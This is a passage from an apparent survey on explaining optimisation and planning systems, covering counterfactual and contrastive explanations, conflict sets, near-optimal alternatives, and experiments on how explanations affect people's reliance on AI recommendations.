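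The changes that work may also lie in separate regions. The following example simplifies one from Kurtz and colleagues by letting only one number change. A system maximises c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ subject to |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, so the permitted plans form a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). At present c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0, so the right-hand corner (1, 0) is best. The questioner wants x₁ to be between −0.5 and 0.5, and may change only c₂. Raising c₂ to 1 or more makes the top corner optimal, and lowering it to −1 or less makes the bottom corner optimal, but no value in between works. A search that improves a working answer in small steps stays in the region where it started, even if the other region contains a smaller change.

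The strong type also requires that no optimal plan lie outside G. Kurtz and colleagues can rewrite this with duality too, but their solver was unreliable on the resulting problem. Changing its accuracy settings sometimes led to a completely different answer, and some answers failed when the researchers checked them.

### Why relative explanations are easier to find

A relative explanation does not need an optimal plan, so the inner problem disappears. What remains still multiplies new prices by new quantities, but a substitution removes these products. Write wⱼ for the new price of product j times its quantity, which is the amount spent on it, and uᵢⱼ for the total amount of nutrient i that it supplies. The conditions become simple sums:

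w₁ + w₂ + … ≤ α cᵀx*, and uᵢ₁ + uᵢ₂ + … ≥ b′ᵢ for every nutrient i.

If the price of product j must stay between l and h, then wⱼ must stay between l xⱼ and h xⱼ, which is also a linear constraint. Once the solver has finished, dividing wⱼ by xⱼ gives the new price. The substitution doesn't help with the weak type, because the same prices and nutrient contents also appear in A′ᵀy ≤ c′, where they aren't multiplied by the quantities.

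The method requires that quantities can't be negative and that the permitted changes to one product don't depend on the changes to another. The measure of distance also has to suit the substitution. Kurtz and colleagues use one suitable measure in their largest tests, which multiplies each product's changes by its quantity in the new plan. A large price change for a product that the new plan barely uses then adds almost nothing to the distance, which may not be what the questioner means by a small change.

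On the biggest problems in NETLIB, a standard collection of linear test problems, the rewritten method took about 5 seconds on average, while the version with products took between 95 and 203 seconds. Many questions had no answer, even though each changeable number could fall to zero or double. On the biggest problems, a relative explanation existed for 45% of the questions when the numbers for one variable could change, and for 65% when the numbers for ten could.

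On a full-sized food-basket problem, relative explanations took a fraction of a second to compute. Weak explanations took up to a minute when only prices could change, and none finished within an hour when nutrients could change too. In a talk, Kurtz gave another example, of a supplier of lentils, rice and chickpeas who wants at least 200 grams of local products in the basket. The relative explanation, a 41.9% cut in the price of lentils, took 1.4 seconds. After ten minutes, the best weak explanation was to halve the price of lentils and raise that of wheat by 25.2%, but the solver had not proved that this was the smallest change. This explanation is more useful to a reviewer than to the supplier, who doesn't sell wheat.

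### Whole-number decisions

Many plans consist of whole-number decisions, such as which clinics to open. The duality argument does not work for these plans, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* proves that the search is harder in a formal sense.

Ordinary whole-number planning is already hard, but checking a proposed plan is easy. If someone proposes a plan that costs at most 43, a computer can quickly confirm that it meets the constraints and costs what they say. Problems with this property form the class NP. No quick check is known for a proposed counterfactual explanation, because confirming it means showing that no permitted plan beats the desired one. The question has two layers, since it asks whether there is a change that makes the desired plan at least as good as every rival. Computer scientists call the class of such problems Σ₂ᵖ, and most believe it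 is strictly harder than NP.

The paper proves that deciding whether any weak or strong explanation exists is as hard as the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ, even if only the numbers in one constraint can change. Even a machine that instantly solved every ordinary whole-number problem would therefore probably need a very long search in the worst case. The paper also proves that, for weak explanations, no fast method can always find a change within a fixed factor of the smallest one, unless the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ are easier than believed.

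This result concerns the worst case, and some questions are easy to answer. If only one limit can change, software can try its possible values in order of distance from the current one, running a what-if analysis for each. For the hotel, it would try 101 rooms, then 102, and so on, stopping at 107.

A reviewer who can solve the planning problem can also check an explanation. For a weak explanation, the reviewer solves the changed problem twice, once as it stands and once with only desired plans allowed. If the best values are equal, the explanation is correct. For a strong explanation, the reviewer must also confirm that the best plan outside the desired set is worse than the best plan in it.

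The paper's exact method looks for the smallest change that rules out every plan cheaper than the desired one. It starts with a short list of cheaper plans and finds a change that makes them all break a constraint. The solver then looks for a cheaper plan that the change still allows, adds it to the list, and repeats the process. It does this for each cost the desired plan might have, which in the tests could be more than 2,500 values.

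In one example, a system must choose from ten items, each with a weight and a cost, so that the total weight is at least 2,358 and the total cost is as low as possible. It picks items 1, 2 and 7, which weigh 2,401 together. A user asks what would have to change for the system to pick item 6. The explanation makes item 1 lighter by 42 and item 7 lighter by 2, and leaves item 6 unchanged. The original choice then weighs 2,357, one unit too little, and the next best choice includes item 6. This shows a reviewer that the original plan has only 43 units to spare, which may be more useful than anything about item 6.

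The researchers tested 960 questions on problems of this kind with 10 to 40 items, and let each weight change by up to 5%. They found the smallest change for 668 questions and showed that 250 had no answer within those limits. The other 42 were unresolved after ten hours, and 32 of these involved 40 items. On larger routing problems, with 45 to 262 locations, they found weak explanations for 22 of 44 questions, in 15 seconds on average. Again, only the numbers in one constraint could change.

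### A faster method that can miss answers

Forty items is small for a real planning problem. In October 2026, Goerigk and colleagues published a faster method that gives up the guarantee of finding the smallest change. It works as follows:

1. The software tries random changes near the present parameters and moves further out until at least one of them produces a desired plan.
2. It tries more changes close to the ones that worked.
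3. It builds a decision tree that separates the changes that worked from those that did not. Each branch of the tree tests whether a certain plan would still meet the constraints.
4. In each part of the tree that seems to work, it calculates the point nearest to the present parameters.
5. It checks these points with the real solver and tries to move them closer still.

The tests in step 3 come from a theorem. Goerigk and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, each constraint in the nearest explanation either stays as it is or ends up where some plan only just meets it. The ten-item example fits this pattern, since the change was just big enough to leave the old choice one unit short. (Its weights were whole numbers. With fractions allowed, the change could have stopped almost exactly at 2,358.)

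They compared the method with the exact one on 159 questions, again with 10 to 40 items. Both methods found an explanation for 125 of them. On these, the new method took a median of 21 seconds, compared with 989 for the exact one, and its median change was 37 units, compared with 36. The new method missed 13 explanations that the exact one found, and found two that the exact one missed. The comparison is not quite even, because only the new method could use fractions. Random trials alone took a median of 10 seconds but found changes about twice as large.

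The second test used facility location, the type of problem in the example of the district with no health centre. It had 50 questions about opening a facility and 50 about closing one, with 50 customers and between 16 and 50 possible sites. The software could cut any customer's demand or any facility's capacity to zero, or double it. It found no explanation for 9 questions of each kind. No other method can solve these problems, so nobody knows how close the explanations it did find are to the smallest change. For questions about opening a facility, a standard decision tree did slightly better than the new tree.

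The method cannot show that an explanation does not exist. If it finds none for a district, there may be no change in demand or capacity that would have given the district a facility, or the search may have missed one. These two cases mean very different things to the people who live there, and the software should not report both as "no explanation".

### Changing the circumstances instead of the numbers

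Many parameters come from a forecast, and a change in them can be hard to picture. A delivery route may depend on predicted travel times for 93 stretches of road, and a list of new times would not explain much to a dispatcher. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2023), in *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization*, therefore change the forecast's inputs, such as the weather or the time of day.

In their systems, a machine-learning model compares the present circumstances s with past cases and gives each past case i a weight wᵢ(s), which is higher for similar cases. The solver then picks the plan with the lowest weighted average cost. To compare the recommended plan x* with an alternative x′, the software looks for the nearest circumstances s′ in which

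w₁(s′)[cost₁(x′) − cost₁(x*)] + w₂(s′)[cost₂(x′) − cost₂(x*)] + … ≤ 0,

where costᵢ is what a plan would have cost in past case i. Forel and colleagues call this a relative explanation. It only requires the alternative to do at least as well as the recommended plan, while their absolute explanation requires it to be optimal. If the alternative would have cost at least as much in every past case, they prove that neither type can exist, unless the two plans tie in the cases that count.

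Their relative type differs from that of Kurtz and colleagues, which compares the desired plan with a fixed cost. In the hotel example, holding back 30 rooms earns as much as the present plan does now if the discounted price is €122.76. At €147.59 it earns as much as holding back 37 rooms would at that same price, and at about €163 it becomes optimal. A reviewer given one of these prices needs to know which comparison produced it.

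Forel and colleagues tried the method on Uber traffic data for downtown Los Angeles. The system recommended a northern route at midday, and they supposed that the company had been using a southern one. The nearest explanation changed only the time of day, from midday to early morning, which made the southern route the best of all. Finding it took about a minute.

A counterfactual explanation might state that the optimised plan would use the southern route if the departure were moved from midday to early morning. This suggests that traffic on the southern route is heavier at midday, but the northern route could instead be slower in the morning. The explanation does not establish which is true, so a dispatcher who wants to know has to look at the travel times.

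The hotel could use the same approach. A manager can judge the statement "The system would have sold 70 discounted rooms on a Tuesday in February" more easily than a mean of 33.5, because the manager remembers what such Tuesdays are like.

### Why a cheap power station is not running

Great Britain's electricity system operator sometimes passes over a cheaper source of power for a more expensive one, and critics have pressed it to explain these "skips". In *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, Fritz and Bukhsh (2025) look for the smallest change in electricity demand that would have brought a given generator into use.

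In one example, a network has five generators, each able to supply 500 megawatts. The cheapest supplies only 234, and someone asks why it does not supply at least 400. It would have done so if demand at one point in the network had been 190 megawatts instead of 140, because the extra demand changes how power flows through the network and relieves a line that was at capacity. This line did not have the highest shadow price, so a reviewer who went by shadow prices alone would have looked at the wrong line.

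In the second example, the system schedules three generators for a day. It meets the morning peak with a generator that costs $50 per megawatt-hour, although one that costs $20 is available. The cheaper generator can change its output by only 40 megawatts an hour, and demand was rising too fast for it. If demand at 7:00 had been about 18 megawatts lower, the system would have used the cheaper generator, and the schedule would have been different from 5:00 until 14:00.

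These answers are useful because they lead the reviewer to the full line or the steep morning rise, though nobody would act on them by changing demand. But Fritz and Bukhsh let only demand change, so they treat the line limits and the generators' prices as correct. A regulator who suspects that the operator entered a wrong limit needs a search in which that limit can change.

The method also saves time by using records of past solutions. For example, if a line was never full in any of them, the search assumes that it won't be full in the explanation either. This reportedly makes the search much faster and gives answers in cases where standard methods take too long. But it can miss the nearest explanation, or fail to find any, if the answer requires a situation that has not occurred before. This weakness matters because people mostly ask for explanations when something unusual has happened.

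### No tests with reviewers yet

None of these researchers tested their explanations on people. In the experiments on whole-number problems, software chose the desired plans largely at random. Fritz and Bukhsh created 200 questions for each test network by looking for generators that ran far below their usual output, which is closer to what a real questioner might do. The food supplier in Kurtz's talk is hypothetical.

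The experiments therefore measure how long the software takes and how small a change it finds. They usually measure the size of a change by adding up the absolute changes in all the numbers, but none of them checked whether people find the smallest total most helpful. In the ten-item example, a reviewer might learn more from a larger change to item 6 alone than from two small changes to items nobody had asked about.

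## Asking why another option was not chosen

A counterfactual explanation shows the hotel's manager which forecast or price would have made 70 discounted rooms the best plan. The manager may instead keep the forecast and prices as they are and ask why the system sells 63 discounted rooms rather than 70. To answer, the software adds the manager's preferred option as a constraint and solves the problem again. If no plan satisfies that constraint, the software finds the rules that prevent it.

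### The price of a concession

In the earlier example of a limit, requiring at least 70 discounted rooms costs the hotel €193 a night, or 1.3% of expected revenue. The seven extra discounted rooms bring in €840, but expected full-price revenue drops by €1,033.

The manager can then ask about a smaller concession. Selling three extra discounted rooms, for a total of 66, would cost only €44, while the next four would cost another €149.

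Whether the hotel should sell more rooms at a discount depends on how much each refusal it avoids is worth in later bookings, which these figures don't show. If each is worth more than about €28, 70 discounted rooms are better than 63. For 70 to be better than every other number, each would have to be worth about €43, the value from the counterfactual calculation.

In larger problems, a new plan can differ from the old one in ways that have nothing to do with the question, as *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) points out. A nurse who asks for one Saturday off might get a roster with forty changes, most of them only because several rosters were equally good. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, therefore have the solver maximise

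α × (quality of the new plan) − β × (number of changes from the old plan).

In one example, Alice asks why a shared depot has no room for her bed. Including her bed, which is worth 2 to her, would push out Bob's, which is worth 4 to him. A short answer gives the total loss of 2, and a full answer lists what each person gains or loses.

The choice of α and β affects the answer. Zehtabi and colleagues asked 100 questions about each of four problems, once with priority to quality and once with priority to few changes. The two settings gave the same loss and the same number of changes for 67 of the depot questions, but for only 9 of the delivery route questions. When few changes take priority, the reported loss can be higher than the request requires, because the solver accepts a worse plan to stay close to the old one. A reviewer who wants to know how much loss a request requires should give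 priority to quality.

### Why people ask this kind of question

The comparison in a "why" question is often unspoken, as Miller notes in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why she opened it rather than letting Michael do it. Each version needs a different answer, so software has to find out which alternative the person has in mind before answering.

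People ask why one option was chosen over another when something surprises them, according to Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018). Comparing two cases also makes the question easier to answer. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that the answer only has to cover the difference between the cases, not every cause of the event.

In the hotel's case, the system holds back 37 rooms rather than 30 because the chance of at least 31 full-price guests is about 82%, well above the 60% needed to make a room worth keeping. The manager can follow this explanation without understanding how the solver works.

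### Questions about plans with many steps

Automated planning is the branch of AI in which software finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) give an example in which two rovers must photograph an object, collect rock and soil samples, and send back the data. The planner's solution takes 53 units of time and has Rover 0 collect the rock sample. A user asks why Rover 1 doesn't collect it. When the researchers forbid Rover 0 to take the rock sample, the new plan takes 63 units.

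That answers the question, but in the new plan Rover 1 does all the work, which the user may find just as odd. The researchers then require Rover 0 to do something, and the planner adds a drive that serves no purpose. Solving again showed how much worse the alternative was, but the reason was in the problem's description. Rover 0 cannot reach the soil site and does not carry the right camera, so the rock sample is the only useful job it can do.

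Fox and colleagues also warn that a planner may undo a forced action straight away and return to its original plan. The new plan then contains the user's suggestion but does not really test it.

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup and colleagues turned seven common types of question into constraints. The largest group, 75 of their 168 questions, was about why the plan contained a certain action at all. Another 35 were about why it used one action rather than another at a particular point.

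They then tested the constraints on 840 automatically generated questions. For 86 of these, the planner found no plan in the time allowed, which does not prove that none exists. Some of the constrained plans were better than the originals. In one problem about moving crates, adding a single constraint shortened the plan from 256 units of time to 171. This can happen because the planner stops at a time limit and returns the best plan it has found. No added constraint can improve a plan that a solver has proved optimal, so a reviewer who sees a gain knows that the original plan was not the best.

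Krarup and colleagues also asked 20 people to use the system to understand a plan for warehouse robots. Half of them saw the differences between the old and new plans highlighted, along with the costs, and their median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5. The others saw the two plans without highlighting, and their median rating was 3. Even in the first group, some participants wanted to know the reasoning behind the planner's choices.

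### When the rules forbid the alternative

Suppose a hospital schedules a child's operation at 8:00 and a knee operation from 9:00 to 11:00. The surgeon asks why the knee operation is not at 8:00. When the software adds an 8:00 start for the knee operation as a constraint, the solver reports that no schedule is possible, which is true but doesn't help the surgeon much.

A better answer gives the smallest set of conditions that cannot all hold together. Every condition in this set matters, because removing any one lets the others hold together. One way to find the set is to remove conditions one at a time and check whether the rest can all hold. If they still can't, the removed condition is irrelevant and stays out; otherwise, it goes back in.

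| Condition removed | Can the remaining conditions hold? | Part of the conflict? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The theatre closes at 14:00 | No | No |
| A hernia operation takes place the same day | No | No |
| No operation starts before 8:00 | Yes, with the child at 7:00 | Yes |
| The theatre takes one patient at a time | Yes, with both at 8:00 | Yes |
| The knee operation takes two hours | Yes, if it took only one | Yes |
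| The child's operation starts by 9:00 | Yes, with the child at 10:00 | Yes |
| The knee operation starts at 8:00 (the request) | Yes, with the original schedule | Yes |

The surgeon learns that a second theatre or an earlier start would help, but keeping the theatre open later would not. The 9:00 limit for the child is also worth checking, since someone may have entered a preference as a strict rule. The conflict set does not show which of its conditions people would be willing to change.

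A problem can have several conflict sets, and a fix has to remove something from each. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Cooking and the match both happen in the evening, so the parent has to drop one of them. If shopping also clashed with cooking, there would be a second conflict set. The parent could then give up either cooking alone or both shopping and the match. Someone who saw only the first conflict might cancel the match and then find that cooking still clashed with shopping.

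*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) avoids this by computing all the smallest conflicts between the user's goals, but the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals.

Users seem to value knowing what makes an option impossible. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) studied which explanations paid online participants preferred when a delivery plan could not follow a suggestion. About 75% of the 60 valid responses favoured explanations that named something every plan following the suggestion would have to achieve but could not, over ones that only showed a single plan failing.

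### From a conflict set to a written answer

Lera-Leri and colleagues have developed a method that turns conflict sets into prose. In their degree planner, one student's plan puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 2, and the student asks why it is not in semester 4. The method has five steps:

1. It turns the question into a constraint, here that Programming Fundamentals takes place in semester 4. Templates cover ten types of question about degree plans.
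2. It adds this to the planner's rules, along with a condition that the new plan must be at least as good as the recommended one.
3. The solver looks for a small set of conditions that cannot all hold.
4. The software turns this set into a "graph of reasons". Each condition becomes a short English sentence, and a line joins any two conditions that involve the same decision, such as whether the student takes a certain subject in a certain semester.
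5. A language model receives the plan, the question and a text version of the graph, and writes the answer.

The student's request conflicts with eight rules. Programming Fundamentals must come before two other subjects, both taught only in spring, and the student needs one of them before a compulsory subject taught only in autumn. If the student took Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, which is in spring, the two spring subjects would have to wait until semester 6 and the compulsory one until semester 7, but the degree has only six semesters.

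The six-semester limit is not among the eight rules, because the model has no decisions for a seventh semester. A conflict set can include only what the modeller wrote as a constraint, so a student who is happy to stay an extra semester would not learn from it that staying might solve the problem.

Step 3 can have three results. If there is no conflict, the alternative is as good as the recommendation. If the conflict involves only the request and the rules, the alternative is impossible. If it also involves the condition about quality, Lera-Leri and colleagues conclude that the alternative is possible but worse. That conclusion can be wrong, because a request can have several conflict sets and the solver returns only one, so the rules alone might still forbid the request. The reviewer can check by removing the condition about quality and solving again.

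This second solve would also give the size of the loss. The method leaves this out because its designers think numerical comparisons make poor explanations. That may be true for students, but a reviewer deciding on a concession needs the number.

The solver also protects against invented reasons. When the researchers asked why Programming Fundamentals was not in semester 3, the language model, given only the plan and the problem data, wrongly answered that placing it there would break the prerequisite rules. The full method found no conflict, and semester 3 would have been just as good.

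The main evaluation compared two sets of answers from the same language model, GPT-4o, to questions about degree plans and construction-style project schedules. One set used the graph. For the other, the model received the same conflict set as a plain list of sentences, so the comparison tests only whether the links between reasons help. The averages come from 65 pairs of answers for each problem:

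| Measure | Degree plans, graph | Degree plans, list | Projects, graph | Projects, list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons mentioned | 84% | 64% | 85% | 69% |
| Number of words | 82 | 62 | 107 | 85 |
| Years of education needed to read the answer | 20.8 | 20.9 | 15.6 | 16.5 |

The list worked as well as the graph when there were fewer than five reasons, and the graph helped most with five to ten. None of these measures counts false statements. Readers also may not want every reason, since Miller found that people usually pick one or two. The reading scores for the degree plans are poor for a tool meant for undergraduates, who have had far fewer than 20 years of education. Lera-Leri and colleagues have not yet tested the answers on students, but they plan to.

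The method is fast enough to use in a conversation. Finding a conflict took about a hundredth of a second for most degree plans. For the project schedules, it took a median of 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds to find the schedule itself.

### When the objective itself is in dispute

The main objection to forcing an alternative and reporting the loss is that the software measures the loss by the system's own objective. If the solver has found the best plan by that measure, every other plan will score the same or worse. The manager who wants 70 discounted rooms will see a loss of €193 even if they are right that refused guests don't come back.

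This matters more because such answers persuade people. Zehtabi and colleagues gave 207 computer science students deliberately unfavourable outcomes in the four problems. In the depot problem, the students' average wish to complain was 4.32 out of 5 before any explanation. It was 2.97 among those then shown what each person would gain or lose, and 4.11 among those shown only an apology saying that the algorithm had generated this outcome. In a study with 40 participants, the contrastive answer also reduced complaints more than a counterfactual one did in the depot problem, but not in a problem about seating wedding guests.

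In these made-up problems, the objective was correct because the researchers had defined it. In a real organisation, an answer in the same form would probably reduce complaints even if the objective was wrong. Complaints are one way reviewers learn that a model omits something, so having fewer of them is not always good.

The loss is still useful to someone who disputes the objective, if they treat it as a price. A manager who knows that 70 discounted rooms cost €193 can argue that the goodwill is worth more. Without the figure, the manager and the owner would not know whether they were arguing over €20 or €2,000.

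### Several measures and several good plans

One reply to the objection is to compare the plans on several measures at once. For the hotel, this gives:

| Measure | 63 discounted rooms | 70 discounted rooms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected revenue | €14,426 | €14,233 |
| Full-price guests turned away, on average | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| Rooms left empty, on average | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Chance of earning less than €12,000 | 3.8% | 1.4% |
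| Average revenue on the worst tenth of nights | €12,050 | €12,890 |

The concession now looks better in some ways, since it leaves fewer rooms empty and makes bad nights less bad. But the manager may not have considered that the hotel would turn away about five more full-price guests a night, and that they might not come back either.

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, automate this kind of comparison for a robot that drives through a building. The robot has to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and avoid intruding on people. For each aim, the software looks for another efficient route that does better on it, then lists what that route would gain and lose. One such route might save 5 minutes but add 0.4 expected collisions. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the software reports how many places the robot would disturb, and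 how badly, rather than a score.

Each explanation ends with the claim that the gain is not worth the loss. This claim only reflects the weights that the designers chose, so a user can disagree with it. In an experiment, Sukkerd and colleagues asked participants to judge whether the robot's route was the best for a given set of preferences. Participants who saw the explanations were more accurate and more confident. This is better evidence for oversight than a satisfaction score, because participants sometimes had to recognise that another route was better to answer correctly.

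A comparison can include only measures that somebody has defined. The hotel's table still has no row for guests who never return, so the manager has to take them into account separately.

The other reply is to offer a list of plans that are almost as good as the best one. Researchers call this modelling to generate alternatives, and *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (2025) cites a 1979 paper by Brill on its use in public-sector planning. The software looks for plans that meet all the constraints and satisfy

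f(x) ≥ (1 − ε) × f(x*),

where x* is the best plan and ε is the share of the objective that people are willing to give up. One traditional method, called "hop, skip and jump", looks for a plan within this limit that relies as little as possible on whatever the earlier plans used.

*Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), on electricity networks, gives two reasons for such lists. People may prefer a plan for reasons that are hard to express mathematically, such as political support. The differences between good plans may also be much smaller than the uncertainty in the data. Both reasons apply to the hotel. With ε at 2%, 18 of the 101 policies qualify, those with 54 to 71 discounted rooms. If the true mean of full-price demand is 36 instead of 40, a policy of 70 discounted rooms earns as much as one of 63.

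A short list of alternatives may miss important options. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) criticises methods that produce such lists for this reason, and instead maps the whole range of near-optimal designs. Its approach relies on any mixture of two acceptable designs also being acceptable, which is not true of whole-number decisions such as which clinics to open.

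Nobody can compare hundreds of plans unaided. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) interviewed stakeholders about their objectives, then used the answers to guide the search for energy plans and to rank the 691 plans it produced. The rankings showed where the stakeholders agreed and disagreed.

Even then, the original objective determines which plans are listed. If the hotel sets ε at 1% instead of 2%, the list includes only plans with 57 to 68 discounted rooms, so the manager's plan for 70 is missing. The manager has to ask about that plan directly to find out what it would cost.

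## How "what if" answers affect people's judgement

Suppose the hotel's manager learns that the system would hold back 30 rooms instead of 37 if the mean forecast were 33.5. The manager may feel better informed, predict more accurately what the system will recommend on other nights, notice when a forecast is wrong, or choose a better number of rooms. An explanation can have one of these effects without the others, and researchers often measure one and draw conclusions about another.

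*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that only 7% of papers proposing a method for counterfactual explanations included any test of it on people.

### Counterfactuals and house prices

Röber and colleagues asked 236 people online to estimate the prices of Dutch houses with the help of a random forest, which the participants knew only as "the AI". They randomly assigned the participants to four groups. The first saw only the AI's estimate, and the second also saw SHAP weights. The third saw a single counterfactual, a set of changes to the house that would have lowered the AI's estimate by 50,000. The fourth saw a range for each feature instead of a single value, such as a living area of 90 to 100 square metres instead of 95.

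For the first 20 houses, participants saw the AI's estimate and any explanation, then gave their own estimate. The group with ranges made smaller errors than the group with no explanation, a small effect of about 0.16 on a standardised scale. SHAP weights and single counterfactuals made no significant difference. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, so the result shows only that ranges were better than no explanation, although Röber and colleagues call them clearly superior.

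For the next 20 houses, participants had no help and had to guess both the true price and the AI's estimate. No group did significantly better at either, even though some participants had just studied 20 counterfactuals about the model and others had seen none.

In the last part, participants chose between the AI's estimate and their own for each of 30 houses, and more accurate results gave them a better chance of winning a gift card. The group shown ranges chose the AI's estimate significantly more often than the group shown no explanation. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, this difference disappeared, and people in every group mostly chose the AI's estimate.

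People generally made larger errors on their own than with the AI, so relying on it more probably reduced their errors on average. But the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, so they can't tell whether the ranges helped people judge which houses to rely on it for or just made them more willing to accept its answers.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports an earlier experiment in which counterfactuals did help people predict a system, though only slightly. Participants studied examples from a formula for blood alcohol, then judged new cases without help. Those who had seen counterfactuals got 63.6% right, compared with 61.4% for those shown causal explanations and 59.0% for a control group.

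### Measuring reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is what people do with a recommendation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that neither shows whether people follow the system in the right cases. For that, researchers need to count two kinds of mistake separately:

overreliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations,

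underreliance rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations.

Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right, and three reviewers check them:

| Reviewer | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Adherence | Overreliance | Underreliance | Right decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80 |
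| Ben | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% | 50% | 12.5% | 80 |
| Carla | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84% | 40% | 5% | 88 |

Ana and Ben make the same number of right decisions, although Ana catches no errors and Ben catches half of them. Adherence doesn't help identify the best reviewer either, because Carla's is between Ana's and Ben's.

Agreement with a wrong recommendation can also be a coincidence, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake alone. In many experiments, people therefore answer first, then see the recommendation and can revise their answer. Researchers can then count how often people who started out wrong switched to a right recommendation, and how often people who started out right resisted a wrong one.

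Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively and met their other criteria. Seven reported that an explanation or other change to the system improved appropriate reliance, five reported that it made reliance worse, and six reported no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studied novices, so the experiments are weak evidence about a revenue manager with ten years' experience.

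### Feeling informed without deciding differently

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of written explanation on 208 people. Each participant saw eight claims, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its level of certainty. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a control group read only a restatement of the verdict and certainty.

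| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Rated helpfulness, 1 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73% | 36% | 3.32 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 3.88 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 3.80 |

People found both kinds of explanation more helpful than none, so a company that tested them with a satisfaction survey would have concluded that they worked. But the differences in how often people used the AI's verdicts were not significant.

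The explanations may have mattered so little because all the participants could open the two documents behind each verdict. Participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. In the control group 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations, so some people apparently read the explanation instead of checking the evidence.

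The documents were on the same screen as the verdict. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources instead, only 10 to 28% of people followed the links. For the hotel, this suggests putting the past bookings used in a forecast next to the recommendation, so the manager can see them without opening another program.

Evidence can mislead too. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants trusted documents more because they contained statistics.

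Sun's (2026) thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes this experiment, distinguishes between whether people find an explanation understandable, whether it helps them do something, and whether it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. An explanation can be clear and convincing but wrong about the model. With an optimiser, a reviewer can catch a false counterfactual by solving the problem again with the "what if" change applied.

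### Why explanations can raise overreliance

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, had 47 trained tutors and 48 people from a site for paid online studies judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI was right in 80% of cases. Participants worked in five conditions, and the averages for the two groups together were:

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
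| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 53% | 70% |
| The AI's answer | 71% | 72% |
| Answer and written reasons | 77% | 74% |
| Answer and highlighted words | 72% | 73% |
| Answer, reasons and highlighting | 78% | 75% |

Written reasons significantly increased overreliance (partial eta squared, the share of variation the reasons account for after setting aside other effects, was 0.086). They also made people reject fewer right answers. These effects roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not change significantly. People took more than ten seconds per case with an explanation and about six with the answer alone.

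The first row shows that people without any help coincidentally made the same mistake as the AI in 53% of the cases it got wrong. Seeing the AI's answer alone raised this to 71%, an increase of 18 percentage points, and written reasons added another 7.

Explanations can have this effect because software can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. If the hotel's forecast is too high, the system still correctly explains why 37 rooms are better than 30 under that forecast. Someone who takes a clear explanation as a sign that the system is reliable is more likely to accept the mistake. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large study with clinical experts, found that text explanations led to severe overreliance, although they could help when combined with highlighted images.

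Explanations also persuade people by matching what they already believe. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, ran an experiment in a European public employment agency between October 2019 and June 2020. An algorithm rated each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more. Counsellors could keep or change the rating, then said how confident they were. Counsellors at three job centres also saw the six features that contributed most to the rating, while those at three others did not.

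Counsellors became relatively more confident when the features matched what they considered strong causes of unemployment. But a match doesn't make a rating more accurate. If the counsellor and the algorithm both overestimate the effect of age, seeing age on the list will make the counsellor more confident in a mistaken rating. With only six centres, differences between them could have affected the result, though Wan and colleagues consider this highly unlikely.

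People may also accept an answer because checking it takes too much effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. People also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

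This suggests judging a "what if" answer by whether people can check it. A manager who reads "The system would hold back 30 rooms if the mean forecast were 33.5" can compare that forecast with last month's bookings, whereas "Holding back 37 rooms is best because demand is strong" leaves nothing to check. The comparison takes a minute if the bookings are already on the screen, but an afternoon if the manager has to find them.

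### Therapists and wrong assessments

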